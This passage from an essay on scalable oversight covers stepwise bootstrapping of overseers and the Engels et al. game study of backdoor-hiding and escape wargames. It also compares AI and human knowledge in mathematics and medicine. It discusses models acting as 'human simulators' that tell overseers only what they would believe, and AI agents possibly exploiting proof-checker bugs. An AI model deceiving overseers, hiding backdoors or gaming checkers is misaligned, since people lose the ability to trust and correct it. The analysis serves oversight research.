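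This test works only if the developers keep the scanner's results out of training. A reporter that passes might also be simulating someone more careful than any of its labelers, though training would have done less to encourage this. Passing would justify some trust in the reporter's answers to questions that inspectors can't check. It would be weaker evidence about questions that the scanner can't check, which would make up most of the gap at the late stage.

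### Raising the overseer one step at a time

Another solution, bootstrapping, is to make the overseer more capable as the models improve. People first check a model that knows little more than they do. Once they trust it, it helps them check a slightly stronger model, which then helps them check the next. The last model may know far more than any person, but only a little more than the people and trusted models that check it together.

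This remedy works only if each assistant passes on what it knows. Suppose each new model correctly answers a further 2% of all questions, which everyone before it got wrong. If all the assistants are honest, the tenth model knows the answers to only 2% of questions that the team checking it would get wrong. If the assistants are human simulators, they tell people only what people would have concluded anyway, and the gap is 20%. So at each step, the remedy depends on having solved the problem at the previous step.

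Using each model to help check the next isn't necessarily circular, because people can check the first model themselves. But the early stage left 0.2% of questions uncheckable, and if each step adds a different 0.2%, 2% will be uncheckable after ten steps. Those could easily include questions about tampering, which an assistant would need to answer honestly to help with the next step.

How people use an assistant also matters. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues warn that deferring to the model on questions people can't answer fails to provide meaningful oversight as models become more capable. Suppose a person knows the answers to 60% of questions and defers on the rest to a model that gets 90% of them right. Together they score 96%. With a better model that gets 98% of the rest right, they score 99.2%, but in both cases the person catches none of the model's mistakes.

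Their preliminary experiment gives a reason to look for this. In it, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions while chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people using it were right 69% of the time. When people also saw the model's arguments for both answers, they were right 73% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the model alone. In both cases, people would have done at least as well by simply accepting the model's answers. The questions and the model are old, but a team that can't do better than deferring to its model has little basis for certifying the next one.

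*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to estimate how well stepwise oversight might work. In the study, language models played four games in which one side tries to get away with something and a usually weaker side tries to stop it. The researchers rated the models in each role using Elo scores, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to win about ten games in eleven. They compared these scores with the models' general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

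The table gives their estimates of how often oversight succeeds when the target system's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's. The estimates assume the best number of intermediate steps.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
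| Backdoor Code | Notice malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap between overseer and opponent widened. More encouragingly, general ability helped the overseer more than the opponent in every game except Backdoor Code. In that game, more capable models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

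Engels and colleagues also derive when intermediate steps help. They assume that every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Take a simple case in which an extra point of general ability adds one point to both sides' skill at the game. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage against an equally capable opponent, perhaps because hiding something is harder than finding it, and the target system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. Their formula then gives these results:

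| Number of equal steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |
| 20 | 89% | 9% |

Smaller steps are safer, but each one is another chance to fail, so adding steps beyond four makes the plan worse. If the overseer had no advantage against an equally capable opponent, the best plan would be a single step, which would succeed only 1% of the time. With an 800-point advantage, the best plan would succeed about 88% of the time. The remedy therefore works best when checking is much easier than deceiving, and a small gap at each step isn't enough by itself.

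Even reliable steps add up to a considerable risk. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed about 60% of the time. For a 95% chance of overall success, each step would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time. Engels and colleagues also consider repeating the whole process. If each repetition carried a 5% risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control would fall to about half after 13 or 14 repetitions.

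Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps fail independently. If the same blind spot caused failures at every step, the chance that all ten succeed could be as high as 95%, but later steps wouldn't help developers discover the blind spot. If developers noticed half of the failures and repeated those steps, the chance that the whole chain succeeds would rise from 60% to about 77%.

The estimates in the first table may be too pessimistic for a human simulator, because the models in these games were actively trying to win, while a simulator only reports what people would believe. The games are also simpler than real oversight. The researchers prompted the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, and tested only single steps directly. People could often have spotted the hidden backdoors, and the models role-played escaping, which is very different from doing it. The exact percentages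 probably mean little, but failures accumulate in the same way whatever the percentages are.

If developers want these assistants to solve alignment as well as check other models, they also need to know whether people can verify alignment research written by AI. That is still an open question.

### Where models stand in late 2026

In mathematics, models can now know far more than their overseers without their answers becoming hard to check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released no version for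 people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gives four reasons for confidence. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that formal statement, and several independent programs accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that one independent checker accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes.

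The small-gap argument isn't needed here, because mathematicians can trust the theorem without understanding the proof or knowing whether Claude reports its beliefs honestly. But they couldn't use Lean to check whether Claude answered some other questions honestly, such as which idea made the proof work.

Even easy checks have to improve as models do. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that powerful AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, which led to a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel (the small program that checks proofs) and in other checkers. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has seen no agent do this without being asked, but built a checker that comes with its own formal proof. The community used this checker on the Riemann proof. Other fields can rarely strengthen their checks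 like this. For example, the owner of the SmartVault can't formally state that "the diamond is still in the room" and have a computer prove it from the camera's footage.

In medicine, the gap is large and there is no such easy check. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On emergency cases, it scored 80% and physicians 47%. The knowledge gap is at least the difference between the scores, so it was at least 47% on the hard cases and 33% on the emergency ones. The hard-case gap is larger than the 40% invented for the late stage.

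According to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), physicians without references were right on 22% of the hard cases, so textbooks and internet searches seem to have closed only 14 points of the 61-point gap, or less than a quarter. The site also relays TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams normally handle such difficult cases. The gap would presumably be smaller with specialists as overseers.

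The researchers could score these answers because the diagnoses were already known. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish how patients would fare, and that a hospital study is planned. A tissue sample or the course of the illness may eventually settle a real patient's diagnosis, but sometimes too late to help.

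A second opinion is quicker but may not settle which answer is right. For one part of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues had two clinicians answer each of 319 medical questions. The clinicians could use the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 questions, neither chose the official answer. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that a version of GPT-4 usually got wrong, and some disagreements may reflect a faulty answer key or differences between British and American practice. But without an answer key, a developer who used these clinicians as the careful check couldn't have told which of their answers to trust.

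A single model can therefore be at different stages in different subjects. Suppose, with invented figures again, that 80% of the questions people ask a model are in early-stage subjects, 15% in middle-stage subjects and 5% in late-stage subjects. At the rates in the first table, about 2.5% of all questions would be checkable cases and about 2.6% uncheckable ones. The late-stage subjects would account for only 8% of the checkable cases but 70% of the uncheckable ones. Developers who checked questions at random would get most of their evidence from subjects where the gap was still small, and would learn little about the subjects where a human simulator misled people most.
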